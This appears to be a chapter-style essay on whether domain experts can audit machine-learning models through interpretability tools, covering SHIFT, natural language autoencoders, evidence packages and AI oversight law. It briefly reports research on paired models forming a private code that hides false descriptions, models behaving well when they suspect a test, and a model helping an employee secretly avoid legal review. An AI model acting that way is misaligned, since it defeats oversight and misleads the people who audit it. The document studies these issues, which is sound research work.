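### Dividing the work

Domain experts and machine-learning specialists could divide an audit into three steps:

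1. A machine-learning specialist or an AI system extracts a claim about the model that is specific enough to be wrong. For example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital might raise the risk when a patient's notes mention an interpreter.
2. A domain expert judges whether that would be a legitimate reason. A doctor might point out that patients who misunderstand their discharge instructions are more likely to return. The same doctor might accept the model for deciding who gets a follow-up phone call but not for deciding who gets a bed.
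3. The specialist tests the claim by removing the interpreter from the notes, or changing the relevant activations, to see whether the prediction changes. The hospital can then check on new patients whether the model overestimates the risk for people who need interpreters.

The skin cancer audit divided the work in roughly this way. The expert never has to interpret an activation, but can judge only what the first step finds. If software finds 60% of a model's shortcuts and the expert recognises 80% of those, together they catch 48%. Even a perfect expert would raise that only to 60%. The third step removes false alarms, but it can't recover a shortcut that nobody noticed.

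### Removing features that a person calls irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes SHIFT, a method centred on a person's judgement. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women from each profession.

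They used sparse autoencoders to break the classifier's activations into features, and estimated how much each feature mattered. If $m$ is the classifier's error on a biography $x$, the effect of a feature $f$ is:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;f;x)=m\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(f=0)\big)-m(x)$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(f=0)$ means switching the feature off and rerunning the rest of the model. A positive result means the classifier does worse without the feature. Doing this for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for each unit of strength, switching the feature off would raise the error by about 0.6.

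This left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched the feature off. They removed the 55 features they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.

| Classifier | Profession right | Gender right | Profession right, worst group |
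|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where chance is 50%. After the researchers removed the features and retrained the classifier on the original data, it was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. They used no biographies of male nurses or female professors to repair it.

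The researchers were the judges, and they knew that gender was the problem because they had planted the shortcut. Words such as "she" are also easy to recognise. The experiment shows that a person's judgements can repair a model, but it doesn't show that a doctor or lawyer could find a shortcut they didn't expect. An auditor who thought to test for gender could also have exposed this shortcut by giving the classifier a male nurse's biography.

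The judgements were possible only because the features were readable. When the researchers tried the same method on individual units of the network, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

Later researchers reduced the human role. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had a language model judge the features, and *SAEBench* (2025) used no judge. But both used SHIFT to score autoencoders on shortcuts the researchers already knew about, so they don't show that software can determine what counts as a shortcut without human input.

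### Describing activations in plain words

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in sentences, so an expert doesn't have to read lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this. One model, the translator, writes a description of the activations at one point in a text. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the translator when the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ are close to the originals $h$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

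$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped the researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A language teacher with no knowledge of machine learning could probably have understood those descriptions, but not have searched the training data.

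Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the method to the public as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) worry that this wording might lead a regulator to treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a suspicious description as proof that the model has done nothing wrong.

### Passing the test without being true

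The descriptions often contain false details. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 translator's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about specific details were.

That post also reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Translators normally start by learning from summaries Claude has written. In this experiment, one translator started with ordinary summaries and another with deliberately false statements Claude had written. After the full training, their reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first translator's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible. One likely reason for the similar scores is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

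Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the score depends on individual claims. Suppose a description $z$ mentions a contract signed in 2019. Software changes only the year, producing $z_{\neg c}$, and measures how much the reconstruction score $\tilde r$ falls:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

If the score barely changes, reconstruction provides no evidence that the year is right. In a released translator for the same Qwen model, Dingeto detected a meaningful fall in the score for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The actual share may be higher because the test is not very sensitive. A claim can also be true without affecting the score, so the 2% does not measure how many claims were true.

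In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the translator and its partner could develop a private code. The translator wrote something false, and its partner had learned to rebuild the activations from those words. A separately trained partner mostly could not rebuild the activations from the same words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their larger systems, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the score.

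Šekrst and Geld illustrate the underlying problem with an imagined description, which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second could be false without the score revealing it. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced its "Texas" feature with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This tested what the feature did, as well as which feature it was.

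### What an expert can verify

A lawyer can check a description against the document the model was reading, and will notice if it mentions a contract that isn't there, but can't check in the same way whether the model was planning to hide something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words, which are more likely to be true. They tested this only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking.

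Better training helps with some of this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that briefly rewarding a translator for true claims and penalising it for false ones made its descriptions considerably more accurate, but longer training made them vague. They also found that a small model could judge a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions can reveal information the model doesn't report when asked. But none of their improvements clearly made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

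An expert therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the translator, such as a probe that reads the activations directly. Dingeto trained a small language model to keep chosen facts easy for probes to read. A separate probe scored true claims above false ones about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without that training. A doctor could help choose the facts, such as whether a patient is pregnant. But the developer would have to choose them before or during training, so this method would not help with an unexpected shortcut.

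Another option is to turn the description into a prediction about the model's behaviour. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, an AI system proposes a cause for some odd behaviour, edits the prompt, and compares 30 answers to the edited prompt with 30 answers to the original. A proposed cause counts as real if the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change is 15 points or less. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly avoid a legal review. The investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

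A compliance lawyer could suggest such a cause and leave the edits to software. A full investigation costs $1 to $2. But the lawyer might not need a description of the activations to think of the cause. Reading such descriptions did not make AI systems better at predicting the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues also found that another AI model could guess the cause in each of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' published cases from the behaviour alone. Neither study tested whether people would benefit from the descriptions.

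Prompt edits also can't easily show whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Making the prompt more realistic may change both the suspicion and the behaviour, but something artificial in the original wording, rather than suspicion, might have caused the good behaviour.

### Evidence packages for policy readers

A regulator will usually see internal evidence in someone else's report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) proposes giving the report's writer a package of evidence in which each item has a source and a note on its limits. Reviewers can then check whether the report uses each item properly.

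Yoo tested the idea by having a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, with ten kinds of package. Some packages contained notes on the passage, and others contained evidence from a second model's internals, such as feature labels and logit lens results. Five reviewers helped check the reports, using scales from 1 to 5.

| Package | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
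|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and less well supported. Combining it with notes made the reports slightly more useful than notes alone did, but increased misuse in all 60 cases. The combination contained about seven times as many items as the notes, so the small gain may have come from the extra material.

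As a placebo, Yoo also included internal evidence from the wrong case. The reports cited it almost as often as the real evidence, 9.65 times on average compared with 10.13. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who knew the policy well might agree with such a report and assume that its technical evidence was sound too.

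The writer was an AI model, and a human auditor might have been more careful. The passages also contained what the writer needed to know, so internal evidence had little chance to help. Still, anyone preparing a package for experts could include a few items from the wrong case, without saying which, to see whether the experts notice.

### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud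 detection, so these duties may not cover systems like the one the fraud analysts used.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance on this condition, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it would not apply to most of the systems in the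 heatmap studies.

Neither the Act nor the exemption requires a doctor to read a model's activations. Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting output, but a hospital could provide heatmaps without helping its doctors notice errors.

### The case for and against relying on experts

The best argument for involving domain experts is that somebody has to decide which reasons a model may legitimately use, and technical skill isn't enough to decide that. A patient's sex may be a good reason to change an estimate of heart disease risk, but an employer generally can't use an applicant's sex to decide whom to hire. An engineer who found a feature for sex in a medical model and a hiring model would see much the same thing in both. Experts can also suggest harmless explanations and practical tests, as doctors did when they connected asthma with intensive care.

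One objection is that experts are slow and expensive. A doctor who spent a minute on each feature of an autoencoder with 8,192 features would need about 137 hours. Software can choose the most influential features, as in SHIFT, but may leave out one that matters only for rare patients. AI systems can already do some of the sorting, and experts could check a sample of their decisions, although this would work only if the experts didn't simply accept the AI's labels.

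A more serious objection comes from Marks, who expects that a method like SHIFT would fail to distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". The two features match wherever experts are right, and an expert would have trouble telling them apart where experts are wrong. An oncologist could rule out a model that relies on a hospital's label, but might approve one that had learned to repeat oncologists' mistakes.

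Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals is unlikely to persuade people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model, unless it is backed by behaviour they can understand. This is a reason to have experts use a suspicious feature to find a case where the model visibly fails. That approach does not work when the model's mistake is too subtle for any expert to recognise, even after an explanation.

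Experts can still recognise many failures in most models that hospitals, courts and banks use now, and asking them for suspicions specific enough to test seems worthwhile. Their approval means much less when a model predicts something they couldn't judge themselves, such as whether an untested drug will cause harm in ten years. A doctor might find the model's apparent reasons sensible, but the hospital would still need to follow patients to learn whether the predictions were right.
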